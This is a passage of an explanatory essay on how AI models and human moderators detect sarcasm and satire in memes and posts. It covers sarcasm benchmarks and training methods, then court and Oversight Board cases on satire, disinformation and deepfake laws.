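| HKE | Both | 84.1 | 72.3 |
| Att-BERT | Both | 82.9 | 77.0 |
| Multi-view CLIP | Both | 85.6 | 84.1 |

On the old version, a text-only program beat every program that used the pictures. Researchers had spent several years designing more elaborate ways to combine picture and text, and some of their apparent progress must have come from hashtags. HKE, the best earlier program that combined the two, scored below the text-only program once the hashtags were removed.

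Qin and colleagues changed the labels and deleted the hashtags at the same time, so their results don't show how much of the drop in RoBERTa's score came from each change. The new labels must have had some effect, because the picture-only program's score rose, and deleting hashtags can't affect a program that reads no text.

Their own program, Multi-view CLIP, makes one judgement from the text, one from the picture and one from the two together, and adds them up. Its score hardly changed. When they removed the part of its training on the text and picture together, its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, more than when they removed either of the other two parts.

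The text is still a strong clue in MMSD2.0. RoBERTa's F1 is 76.2, well above the roughly 60 that a program would get by calling every test post sarcastic. Relying on the text need not be another shortcut, because a remark like "another great Monday" is recognisably sarcastic without a picture. Zhou and colleagues also found that a meme's text helped models detect irony more than its picture did, whereas the picture mattered more for allusion and exaggeration.

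### Does a conflict between picture and text mean sarcasm?

One post in MMSD pairs the words "I love the traffic in this city so much" with a photograph of a traffic jam. Many researchers have concluded from examples like this that sarcasm is a conflict between picture and text. According to a prompt in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026), a picture and text that agree express "a straightforward attitude", and a model should consider sarcasm, irony or humour if they diverge. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) likewise attributes the success of combined programs to their ability to detect a contradiction in sarcasm.

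A conflict between image and text is a useful hint of sarcasm, but it can also occur without sarcasm. The meme that pairs Degas's absinthe drinker with lunch breaks joins two unrelated things and is not sarcastic. Somebody may also attach the wrong photograph by mistake.

Sarcasm can also occur without such a conflict. If a politician has just broken a promise, a flattering portrait of him with the words "a man of his word" is sarcastic, though the picture and the words agree. In other posts, the contrast is between two pictures. For *MMSD3.0*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10,000 items from Twitter and Amazon reviews, each with two to four images. One item puts the right-wing activist Laura Loomer next to Count von Count, the vampire from *Sesame Street*. A program that compares one picture with one text can't detect that joke. The annotators could look up background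 information, which is a sensible way to label sarcasm but gives them an advantage over a program that has only the post.

A model can catch most sarcastic posts by labelling too many posts as sarcastic. *Focus on What You Need* reports that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, caught 96.5 percent of the sarcastic posts in MMSD without extra training, but only 59.4 percent of the posts it called sarcastic had that label. Some of the others may have been sarcastic too, since Qin and colleagues found faults in the labels. Those faults can't account for many of the false alarms, though, because the recheck changed only 78 posts in the test set and the model must have raised about 600 false alarms.

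### PragMatch: intended and accidental conflict

In August 2026, a new test separated conflict that the author intended from conflict that arose by accident. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, took 1,000 pictures from sarcastic posts in MMSD2.0 and gave each of them three captions, which makes 3,000 pairs. For the traffic jam, the captions might look like this:

| Caption | Example | Sarcastic? |
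|---|---|---|
| The original sarcastic one | "I love the traffic in this city" | Yes |
| A literal description by an AI model | "Cars queue on a wide street" | No |
| A literal description of a similar-looking picture | "A bus waits beside a bridge" | No |

The bus caption conflicts with the picture by accident, so a program that equates conflict with sarcasm will wrongly label it sarcastic. The most important measure is therefore paired accuracy, the share of pictures for which a program is right about both the sarcastic caption and the accidental mismatch. Tossing a coin for each caption would give 25 percent.

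Two people judged 400 items and were right about 85.8 percent of single items and 71.5 percent of pairs. They never mistook an accidental mismatch for sarcasm, so all their errors came from missing the sarcasm of an original post. More than a quarter of the posts labelled sarcastic did not seem sarcastic to readers who had only the picture and the words.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered yes or no without explaining why. The last column gives the AUROC for telling sarcastic captions from accidental mismatches.

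| | Sarcastic | Accidental mismatch | Both | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 7.7 | 98.0 | 7.4 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 13.9 | 99.3 | 13.4 | 0.900 |
| Idefics2 8B | 10.4 | 96.7 | 10.2 | 0.825 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 62.5 | 85.9 | 50.6 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 86.6 | 86.3 | 73.9 | 0.935 |
| People | 71.5 | 100 | 71.5 | not reported |

Qwen2.5-VL has an AUROC of 0.90 but a paired accuracy of 13.4 percent. This is possible because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks the captions, while paired accuracy depends on its yes-or-no answers. Each caption's score is the logarithm of the model's probability of answering "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability of answering "no", and the model answers "yes" when the score is above zero. If a sarcastic caption scores −1 and a mismatch scores −4, the model has ranked them correctly but answers "no" to both, so it gets the pair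 wrong.

Qwen2.5-VL behaved like this most of the time. A moderator with some labelled examples could lower the model's threshold and probably get much better decisions from it. That would help less with InternVL2.5, whose scores separate the two kinds of caption poorly. A paired accuracy below 25 percent, the rate expected from random guessing, doesn't mean a model's scores are less informative than random guesses, because always answering "no" would get half of these captions right and none of the pairs.

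LLaVA had a different problem. It called more than half of the plain descriptions sarcastic, even though they matched their pictures.

Mukhametsharip and colleagues also added misleading cues to the mismatched captions, including "lol", hashtags, words such as "ironic", and mentions of text supposedly visible in the picture. Three people checked 150 edited captions, and by majority vote 94 percent kept their original label. But LLaVA's accuracy on mismatches fell from 85.9 to 9.4 percent when the caption mentioned text that wasn't there, and Qwen3-VL 32B's fell from 86.3 to 23.9 percent when the caption included words such as "ironic".

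PragMatch's main weakness is that its captions differ in style. Twitter users wrote the sarcastic ones, and AI models wrote the rest. A simple text classifier trained only on the captions got 99.6 percent of items and 99.3 percent of pairs right. Three of the four smaller models did better on pairs without the picture, and LLaVA rose from 50.6 to 71.6 percent. A high score on PragMatch is therefore weak evidence that a model understands sarcasm. The experiments with added cues avoid this problem because they compare each caption with an edited version of itself.

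The main experiments used four small, older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers later added two others, including Qwen3-VL 32B, which did slightly better on pairs than the two people. It also seems to use the picture, since its paired accuracy fell to 53.8 percent without the picture. The researchers didn't test any of the leading commercial models.

Qwen3-VL's good result depended on the prompt. When the researchers prompted it to reason in steps before answering, its paired accuracy fell from 73.9 to 11.9 percent because it labelled 86 percent of the accidental mismatches sarcastic. One step was to state the author's intended message. When the caption came from another picture, no such message exists, but a capable model can probably generate one, much as Grice's reader looks for a reason two things appear together.

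### From labelling sarcasm to explaining it

A moderator can't tell from a "sarcastic" label what the author thinks, so researchers also ask models to explain posts. *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Basnet, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on both tasks. Their classification accuracy on the MMSD2.0 dataset ranged from 46 to 73 percent. Gemma 3 27B was the best classifier but explained posts badly, while a LLaVA model that classified no better than chance scored highest on the main measure of explanation quality.

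Basnet and colleagues conclude that the two skills are separate. That may be true, but their measure compares an explanation with the picture, so a plain description of the picture would score well, and LLaVA may just have been good at describing things. An explanation of why "what a great view!" is sarcastic has to mention the view the author was hoping for, which isn't in the picture.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MemeReaCon*, created a more demanding test. It contains 1,565 memes from five Reddit communities, including ones for programmers and for British humour, and keeps each meme together with its title, the text of the post and the highest-rated comment. In one of their examples, a meme refers to the difference between a "stack" and a "heap". Programmers know these as two areas of a computer's memory, while other people will think of a tidy pile and an untidy one. MemeReaCon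 has four tasks:

- decide whether the post's text explains the meme or the meme illustrates the text
- decide whether the comment supports, contradicts or extends the post, and whether it is meant literally
- explain how the post, the meme and the comment are connected
- state what the poster intended, such as to amuse people or to complain

Three trained annotators labelled each post. In a trial on 500 posts, six annotators agreed well about the poster's intent, with a kappa of 0.81. But all six were PhD students familiar with internet culture, they had the comment to guide them, and nobody asked the posters what they meant.

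The usual score for the last task is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. Suppose the reference is "the poster is complaining about work". The answer "the poster hates going back to work" is correct but shares only three words with it in order, so it scores 46 percent. The answer "the poster is happy about work" is wrong but shares five, so it scores 83 percent. So a ROUGE-L of 40 percent doesn't mean a model understood 40 percent of the posts. The researchers also report BERTScore, which compares meanings more loosely.

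### Intent Projection

A post might complain about work by showing a cheerful cartoon dog with the caption "another great Monday", but models often just describe a happy dog. *Beyond the Literal* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) proposed Intent Projection, a training method with four main steps, to prevent such literal readings.

**1. Subtract what each part conveys alone.** A vision-language model turns a post into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Zhao and colleagues treat this as the sum of a literal part, a pragmatic part (why the author posted it) and some noise. To estimate the pragmatic part, the method summarises the picture and the text as one vector each, and combines the two summaries into a third vector, *c*. It then removes from *c* everything that lies along the direction of either summary:

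pragmatic part = (*I* − *P*)*c*, where *P* = *U*(*U*ᵀ*U*)⁻¹*U*ᵀ

The two columns of *U* are the directions of the picture summary and the text summary, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. *P* keeps only the part of *c* that is a combination of those two directions, so *I* − *P* keeps the rest. In three dimensions, suppose the picture's direction is (1, 0, 0), the text's is (0, 1, 0) and *c* is (5, 3, 2). Then *Pc* is (5, 3, 0) and (*I* − *P*)*c* is (0, 0, 2).

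The remainder isn't guaranteed to be the author's intent, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim to recover that intent exactly. The model still receives the full picture and text, with the remainder as one extra input. Subtraction suits the skunk meme better than "another great Monday", where most of the sarcasm is already in the text and subtracting might remove it.

**2. Labelling the displayed and intended feeling.** A small classifier assigns the post to one of four categories, and the model receives that category as a short tag. The examples are invented, except for the Monday post.

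| | Intended feeling is positive | Intended feeling is negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Displayed feeling is positive** | Sincere: "We won!" | Sarcasm: "another great Monday" |
| **Displayed feeling is negative** | "Dark joy": "This puppy has ruined my life", from a proud owner | Sincere: "My car broke down again" |

An ordinary sentiment label has only one axis, so it can't record a difference between displayed and real feelings. On posts where the two differed, replacing the grid's four boxes with a single axis lowered tag accuracy from 64.2 to 51.7 percent. The grid is still a version of "flip the sentiment", though. Both lifeboat posters display cheerfulness and feel something negative, so both belong in the sarcasm box, even though one is negative towards the council and the other towards his neighbours.

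The model answers in three parts. It describes the literal content, then reasons about why somebody put the picture and text together, and finally states the intent. Zhao and colleagues used the model to produce its own training examples. They showed it the title and top comments as hints, then trained it to reach the same answers without the comments. In one test, using human answers instead improved the final score by only 1.1 points.

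**4. Penalise answers that repeat the description.** In the last stage, the model tries out answers and earns a reward for each:

reward = similarity to the reference answer − λ₁ × similarity to its own literal description + λ₂ if the feeling tag is right + λ₃ if the format is right

The λs are weights. If λ₁ is 0.5, an answer about a happy dog with a similarity of 0.4 to the reference and 0.9 to the literal description would get 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 from the first two terms. An answer about dreading work with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 would get 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. Training at this stage doesn't adjust the literal description, so the model can't raise its score by describing the picture badly.

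Many posts are meant literally, so the penalty could easily be too strong. When Zhao and colleagues set λ₁ too high, the model rejected literal readings too often and its scores fell. Values between 0.3 and 0.7 worked best.

One example uses the Drake template, with the rapper rejecting "Stable job with benefits" and approving of "Following my passion of collecting vintage spoons". A model that had learned only the three-part format produced a literal interpretation, that the poster would rather collect spoons. With the full method, it correctly interpreted the meme as a joke about the poster's own indecision.

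### How much Intent Projection helps

The table compares an open model before and after this training with three commercial models that had no special training.

| Model | MemeReaCon intent (ROUGE-L, %) | MMSD2.0 (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 20.4 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3 8B with Intent Projection | 35.6 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3 | 85.2 |
| Gemini (version uncertain) | 44.9 | 86.9 |

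*Beyond the Literal* calls the last model Gemini 3 Flash in its main results but gives the same MemeReaCon scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro elsewhere. Its introduction also attributes the 44.9 to the 2025 study, which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so at least that score is probably the older model's. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026.

There may be little room left for improvement on MMSD2.0. Multi-view CLIP, a small 2023 model trained on that collection, reached 85.6 percent, about the same as the commercial models. The two people who tried PragMatch missed 28.5 percent of the sarcastic posts they saw from the same collection. The remaining errors may therefore come as much from the labels as from the models.

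On MemeReaCon, most of InternVL3's gain came before the penalty was added. Training it to write three-part answers raised its score from 20.4 to 29.9, and rewarding answers close to the reference raised it to 32.6. The full method, which includes the penalty, added the last 3 points. Some of the earlier gain may reflect style, since a model that learns to phrase its answers like the references will share more words with them. The subtraction that gives the method its name seems to matter less than the answer format. In tests on a Qwen model, the score fell by 1.7 points without the subtraction and by 8.6 without the three-part format.

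The penalty helped most when a post's intended meaning was far from a literal description. Zhao and colleagues divided the posts into thirds by this distance. In the furthest third, the full method scored 31.3, compared with 25.1 for the same training without the penalty. In the closest third, the two scores were almost identical, at 39.4 and 39.6, so the penalty doesn't seem to have made the model find hidden meanings in plain posts. Gemini's score also fell as this distance grew, from 51.2 in the closest third to 38.7 in the furthest.

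The reference answers can be doubtful. One post shows the well-known cartoon of a dog in a burning room who says "This is fine", under the title "everything is under control". According to the reference answer, it is political satire about officials who deny a crisis. Neither the picture nor the title mentions politics, and a student could post the same thing the night before an exam.

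## Satire and parody: when the false content is not meant to deceive

Satirists often invent events, quotations or whole news stories and expect the audience to recognise the invention. Satire is criticism through this kind of invention or exaggeration, and parody does it by imitating a source, such as a newspaper or a politician's voice. A fact-checker would have to mark much of it false, so anyone who wants to act against false content needs a way to tell satire from a hoax or disinformation. Two questions help:

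| | Is the content false? | Is the audience meant to notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Satire and parody | Often | Yes |
| Hoax | Yes | Not at first, though the hoaxer may plan to reveal it |
| Disinformation | False or misleading | No |
| Misinformation | False or misleading | The person sharing it hasn't noticed either |

The second question is about the author's intent, so whether a post is satire or disinformation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. A hoax and disinformation also look alike when posted, because only the hoaxer knows whether he will admit the deception.

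### When satire loses its source

Suppose a satirical website covers the town in the lifeboat drawing and runs the headline "Council orders every household to give up a bedroom". Readers of the site can see its name and the other headlines, one of which reports that seagulls want a seat on the planning committee. Then somebody posts a screenshot of the bedroom headline alone. If he believes the headline, his post is misinformation. If he knows it is a joke and wants to make his neighbours angry, the post is disinformation. If he knows it is a joke and assumes his friends will recognise the site, the post is still satire.

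In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a video about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign in which an AI imitation of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers, Kohls labelled the video as parody. Elon Musk then shared it with his much larger audience without the label. Many viewers would still have recognised the joke, since no candidate talks like that about herself, but those who didn't could no longer rely on the label.

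Readers can believe invented stories even when they are labeled as satire. In 2018 Eli Saslow of *The Washington Post* profiled Christopher Blair, a liberal who wrote invented stories for a Facebook page aimed at conservatives. The page described itself as satire and told readers that nothing on it was real. Many believed the stories anyway, and Blair and his friends mocked them for it. His friends were meant to notice the invention, but the joke depended on other readers missing it. For those readers the stories were closer to a hoax, despite the label. When a post has two audiences, the question of whether it is meant to deceive has no single answer.

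### How people misread satire

*The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) tested how 332 people understood Stephen Colbert, who played a pompous conservative commentator on *The Colbert Report*. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to think that he was being satirical. Finding satire funny is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood it.

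For *Too many people think satirical news is real* (2019), R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen picked ten of the most widely shared false political stories every two weeks for six months and asked more than 800 Americans whether claims based on them were true. Of the 120 claims, 23 came from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, and nine from The Onion. At least 15 percent of Republicans called eight of the Babylon Bee claims "definitely true", including one based on made-up quotations from Ilhan Omar. Democrats more often believed claims from The Onion. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

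These figures don't show how many people read a satirical article and took it for news. The researchers asked about short factual claims, and someone who had never seen the article could have called a claim true because it fitted their opinion of Omar or Conway. It still matters that people believed the claims, but satire may not have been the cause in every case.

Labelling satire seems to help. In an experiment with 218 people, Garrett and Poulsen compared several warnings on false Facebook posts. A notice that the publisher described itself as a source of humour reduced both belief and willingness to share, while warnings from fact-checkers or other users had no clear effect. A second experiment with 610 people gave the same result. This may be because people resent being corrected by a fact-checker but have less reason to argue with a publisher who says it was joking. The notice works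 only if it stays attached to the post.

### How well programs separate satire from false news

Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, trained ten small language models to distinguish satire from fake news. They used 20,000 post titles from Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts. Half were from satire and half from posts that Fakeddit classes as misleading or manipulated. The titles averaged 83 characters, about the length of a meme's caption, and the models received no images.

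The most accurate model, MiniLM, got 87.6 percent right. RoBERTa was almost as accurate, at 87.4 percent, but made different mistakes:

| Out of 1,000 posts of each kind | MiniLM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Satire that the program calls fake news | 131 | 78 |
| Fake news that the program calls satire | 118 | 175 |

A platform that wanted to protect satirists might prefer RoBERTa, but would then let more fake news through as satire.

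The results probably provide little evidence about intent. Fakeddit labels posts largely by the Reddit community they came from, so a program can do well by learning each community's style. Even the smallest model, which has only 4.4 million parameters and can't store much information about politics, reached 82.4 percent. The "fake news" label is also doubtful. Fakeddit's manipulated posts come from a Reddit contest in which people edit photographs for fun, so a quarter of the test consists of posts that WISE treats as deceptive even though their audience knew the pictures were altered. Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other platforms or to posts with pictures.

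*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes another program, which estimates a text's risk of viral misinformation without trying to decide whether the text is true. GPT-4o mini scores the text on 19 features, such as emotional language, a threatening enemy and claims that nobody could disprove. A simple statistical model then converts the scores into a risk estimate. The program's macro-F1 was about 0.79 on texts outside its training data.

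Satire can score high on the same features. A mock news story may well have a ridiculous villain and a claim that nobody could disprove, because it imitates stories that have them. FakeSpotter therefore has a separate irony score, which feeds into a warning to the user but doesn't correct the risk estimate. The warning is the average of three numbers from 0 to 100: the irony score, how much the scores vary when GPT-4o mini repeats the task, and the gap between two risk estimates. A text with the highest possible irony score and zero on the other two would get a warning of only 33.

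Spitale and Germani say this doesn't solve the problem, which they call a structural limitation of any method that examines linguistic form without access to the author's intent or the wider context. That seems right, because a satirist's imitation could match a false story word for word, just as the two lifeboat posts use the same file.

More capable models can at least use what they know about the world. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (October 2026), Gupta, Liu and Joshi asked models to explain articles from The Onion and The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the explanations from 1 to 5. On 100 Australian articles, two versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 4.9 and 5 for explaining how the satire worked, and between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying the real event or person behind it. Four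 small open models scored about 2 for identifying the event or person, and often repeated the article's invented characters and events as if they were real.

The small models explained satire better when the prompt split the task into steps: what the narrator says, what the author believes, and how the gap between the two creates the satire. Llama 3.1 8B's explanation score on the Australian articles rose from 2.8 to 3.6. But every article in the test was satire, so the test did not measure whether the models could recognise it, which a moderator has to do first. A model that explains satire this well might also be good at recognising it, but it might equally invent a satirical purpose for a false story if someone suggests there is one.

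### The case for an exception, and how people can abuse it

Most rules about harmful content would cover satire without an exception, because a cartoonist mocking a bigot may have to repeat what the bigot says. *United States v. Mackey* (2024), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the US Supreme Court defended satirical cartoons in 1988, when it ruled on a magazine's obscene parody of the minister Jerry Falwell. The court held that a public figure can't recover damages for emotional distress over a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact, made with the required degree of fault. The comment also warns of a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful jokes because they can't tell what a prosecutor will treat as a crime.

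The argument against an exception for satire is that satire is easy to claim. Someone who tried to deceive people can say "it was satire" after he is caught, or add a label beforehand that he expects nobody to read. The exception then protects people who planned to use it as an excuse. A false story also does the same harm to a reader who believes it whether or not its author was joking. Cases like Blair's show that people believe some stories labeled as satire, but they don't show how often anyone uses the label to hide an intent to deceive.

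Facebook used to allow humour that would otherwise break its hate speech rule, but dropped this exception following a civil rights audit in 2020. According to the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* (2021), the company said it couldn't define what people find funny in a way that worked at its scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire, which it defined as irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions". A moderator who applies this definition has to judge the author's purpose, which may be harder than judging whether a joke is funny.

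### The "Two Buttons" decision

In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a comment containing a version of the two-buttons meme, with a Turkish flag over the sweating man's face. The buttons were labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Two moderators reviewed the comment and chose different rules against it, one on hate speech and the other on cruelty towards victims. Facebook removed it under the cruelty rule. When the user appealed, Facebook decided that the hate speech rule was the right one but did not tell the user.

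The Oversight Board overturned the removal. Its majority thought the user was mocking the Turkish government for denying the genocide while also justifying it, and relied on these clues:

- People usually use this template to point out a contradiction, not to support either option.
- The flag on the sweating face linked the dilemma to the Turkish government, whose position on the genocide is well known.
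- A "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically, came before the meme.

The minority thought the user might be endorsing the statements and found that the user had not properly explained the intended humour. In the appeal, the user had said that the comment pointed out the irony of a historical event and that "historical events should not be censored". This explanation leaves the user's intent largely unclear. The minority accepted that satire can be ambiguous, but held that its target should be clear.

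The majority has the better argument, because the two statements contradict each other. If the genocide never happened, nobody could have deserved it. A sincere denier would have little reason to put both claims side by side and show somebody sweating over which to choose. But a reader needs to know the template to see this quickly, and a moderator who judges each statement separately will read the second button as an ordinary insult to Armenians.

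The majority relied mainly on a different exception, for people who repeat hate speech to condemn it, and said the satire exception could also apply. Users could not have known about the satire exception because it wasn't in the public rules. In its statement about the case, in Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2023), Facebook says it does not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire".

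The board recommended that Facebook publish its satire exception, give moderators enough time and access to local staff to judge satire, and let users claim an exception when they appeal. Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its 'Satire Exception' for Moderating Content* reported that the company agreed to publish it, and Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* records a commitment to let users claim exceptions. The wording Meta added to its rules allows the offending part of a post only if the author is satirising it, or attributing it to someone else to mock or criticise them. This fits the Two Buttons meme well, but it would protect less of the humour that simply insults a group, even if everyone can tell that the author is joking.

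### Mackey's vote-by-text memes

In the last week of the 2016 US presidential campaign, Douglass Mackey posted two memes, one in English and one in Spanish, that told Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. Mackey supported Donald Trump and had about 51,000 Twitter followers under the name Ricky Vaughn. Americans can't vote by text, so the memes were false. The English one looked like a campaign advertisement, with small print naming the Clinton campaign as its funder. Unlike the Harris video, it contained nothing absurd that might alert a reader, apart from the offer to vote by text.

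In 2023 a jury convicted Mackey of conspiring to injure citizens in the exercise of their right to vote, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. Before the trial, another judge had written that the jury must acquit if it found the memes were satire. He thought the jury should decide whether a reasonable reader would see satire or a factual claim. But according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, the jury's instructions apparently left that question out, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the jurors thought the memes were satire.

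The comment argues that the memes could hardly have fooled anyone, that the meme format is satirical by nature, and that people on both sides posted memes of this kind in 2016. Its claim about the format goes too far, because people also use memes for sincere political messages, and calling a picture that imitates an advertisement a meme does not make it a joke. But the comment is right that the jury should have had to answer the question.

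Mackey testified that anyone would know you can't vote from home. He said he wanted the memes to spread, annoy the media and the Clinton campaign, and distract them from their message. That sounds more like a hoax on the media than satire, because the media would be annoyed only if they thought voters might believe the memes.

About 5,000 people texted the number. Some may have believed the meme, while others were probably curious. Around 98 percent received an automatic reply saying the advertisement did not come from the Clinton campaign. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting.

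In July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed Mackey's conviction and ordered an acquittal, but it did not decide whether the memes were satire (*United States v. Mackey*, 2025). The law covers only conspiracies, so prosecutors had to prove that Mackey had agreed with other people to stop citizens from voting. Their evidence came mainly from private Twitter groups. In one group that Mackey belonged to, members had posted 12 messages about the plan over two days. The group received more than 600 messages a day, and nothing showed that he had read those 12. He had downloaded his memes from 4chan, where anyone could find them.

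The court said some people might share such a meme as pure satire, and others because it had fooled them and they wanted to spread the word. A third meme, which Mackey had only reposted, carried Trump's slogan as a hashtag, #MAGA, and the court thought this was at odds with an attempt to deceive Clinton's supporters. The hashtag is a reasonable clue but not a strong one, since a careless reader could miss it as easily as a satire label.

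The clearest evidence about intent concerned other members of the group and was not visible in the memes themselves. Members had discussed how to stop Trump's supporters from believing the memes and staying at home, and one suggested a way to make the memes "more believable", which satirists don't normally worry about. Another member, who pleaded guilty, testified that he had hoped Clinton's voters would see his posts and "vote incorrectly".

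### California's deepfake laws and the Harris video

*Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that after Musk shared Kohls's video of Kamala Harris, California governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". On 17 September 2024, Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic but fake recordings or images. One, AB 2655, required large platforms to deal with such content. The other, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content, with malice, in the 120 days before an election, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the laws, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later joined the case.

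AB 2839 covered altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic recording. It allowed satire and parody only with a label, in a format the law specified, stating that the content was digitally altered. California argued that the law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause real harm and left a safe route for parody, as summarised in the court's October 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

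The state had a fair point that the law did not apply to a video no reasonable person would mistake for a real recording, so the satirist did not need to label it. Only the most convincing parodies needed a label, and they are the most likely to mislead people once they lose their source. But in practice the boundary was unclear. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California could not say whether Kohls's video broke the law. His lawyers also complained that the required label was too large to fit on his videos.

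Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that political deepfakes can threaten elections, citing robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that could harm a candidate and not fakes that could help one. It also let almost anyone who received such content sue, even if it had done them no harm. He wrote that the labels would "kill the joke", a phrase Bloomberg Law used in its headline, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025).

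Mendez did not need a test for recognising satire. He described Kohls and the other plaintiffs as parodists and humorists, and said their posts contained false, exaggerated and hyperbolic information. The exaggeration in the Harris video is decent evidence of satire, but disinformation also contains exaggeration. Under California's law, the main evidence would have been the label, which is easier to check but can also be added by a deceiver.

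He suggested that the state could instead write a narrower law against provably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Such a law could have covered Mackey's memes but not the Harris video. Whether the author was joking would also matter less, since a voter who believes a joke about the election date could still miss the election. A court would still have to decide how to treat an obvious joke, such as the old line that one party votes on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday.

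Mendez had also struck down AB 2655 earlier in August 2025. California appealed the following month, and the case appears to be pending. The plaintiffs' March 2026 brief defends the ruling against AB 2655, as does the Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026), which announces another brief supporting the plaintiffs. So the ruling against AB 2839, the law with the parody labels, seems to stand. Other states with similar laws have had similar trouble. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge in Montana ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's new law on election deepfakes.

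## Whether the author's intent can be read from the post

The best evidence about what the people around Mackey intended came from their private messages, which a moderator would not have. A moderator usually has only the post. Long before image memes became common, people were complaining about how little a post reveals about its author's intent. In 1983 Jerry Schwarz warned users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, that readers easily misunderstand sarcasm when they can't hear the writer's voice or see any gestures. He recommended adding a sideways smile, :-), to mark a joke.

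### Poe's law

According to Poe's law, some readers will mistake a parody of extreme views for the real thing unless the author clearly signals a joke. The law comes from an August 2005 debate about creationism on christianforums.com. One user said the winking face in a post was a good idea because people might otherwise think the post was serious. Nathan Poe replied that, without a smiley or "other blatant display of humor", someone would mistake any parody of a creationist for the genuine article. People have since applied his remark to all kinds of extremism.

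Poe's law began as a joke in an online argument, not as a research finding, although the conservatives who thought Stephen Colbert meant what he said are a good example of it. The law is also weaker than people sometimes assume, because it holds even if 95 out of 100 readers recognise a parody and only five don't. Poe was describing readers who take a joke seriously, but extremists benefit more when readers take sincere extremism for a joke.

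### Ambiguity on purpose

In December 2017, Ashley Feinberg's HuffPost article *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* described a leaked 17-page style guide for writers at The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website run by Andrew Anglin. According to the article, the guide says the site aims to spread nationalism and antisemitism "to the masses", and it heavily emphasises memes. It compares humour to the cherry flavour in children's medicine, and instructs writers to keep the tone light because most people are uncomfortable with open, unironic hatred.

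Salon (2017) quotes an instruction from the Daily Stormer's guide that racial slurs should seem half-joking, "like a racist joke that everyone laughs at because it's true". The Forward's *Leaked playbook shows how the Daily Stormer makes anti-Semitism cool* quotes a passage about newcomers to the site, who "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not". The guide's author then calls this a ploy and adds that he really does want to kill Jews.

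We know what this site's jokes were for only because somebody leaked the instructions. The articles and memes alone would have left newcomers in doubt, as Anglin wanted.

Feinberg tells readers who wonder whether such people mean it that they always do. That is fair for Anglin, but it can't be true of everyone who posts a tasteless joke. Anglin's method depends on many people making similar jokes without meaning them, since otherwise nobody would give his writers the benefit of the doubt.

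### Figleaves

Jennifer Saul, the philosopher who wrote about dogwhistles, describes a related device, the racial figleaf, in *Racial Figleaves, the Shifting Boundaries of the Permissible* (2017). A racial figleaf is something a speaker adds to an openly racist remark that makes the audience doubt whether the remark or the speaker is racist. The crudest example is "I'm not a racist, but…", and another is "Some of my best friends are black". A speaker can also add the figleaf days later.

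Saul gives a more effective example in a summary of her later book, published in Zeringue's *Jennifer Saul's "Dogwhistles and Figleaves"* (2024). When Donald Trump called Mexicans rapists, he added that he was sure some of them were good people. Everybody heard the racist meaning, as they would not have with a dogwhistle, and the addition gave them a way to excuse it. Speakers can also use a figleaf after somebody exposes their dogwhistle.

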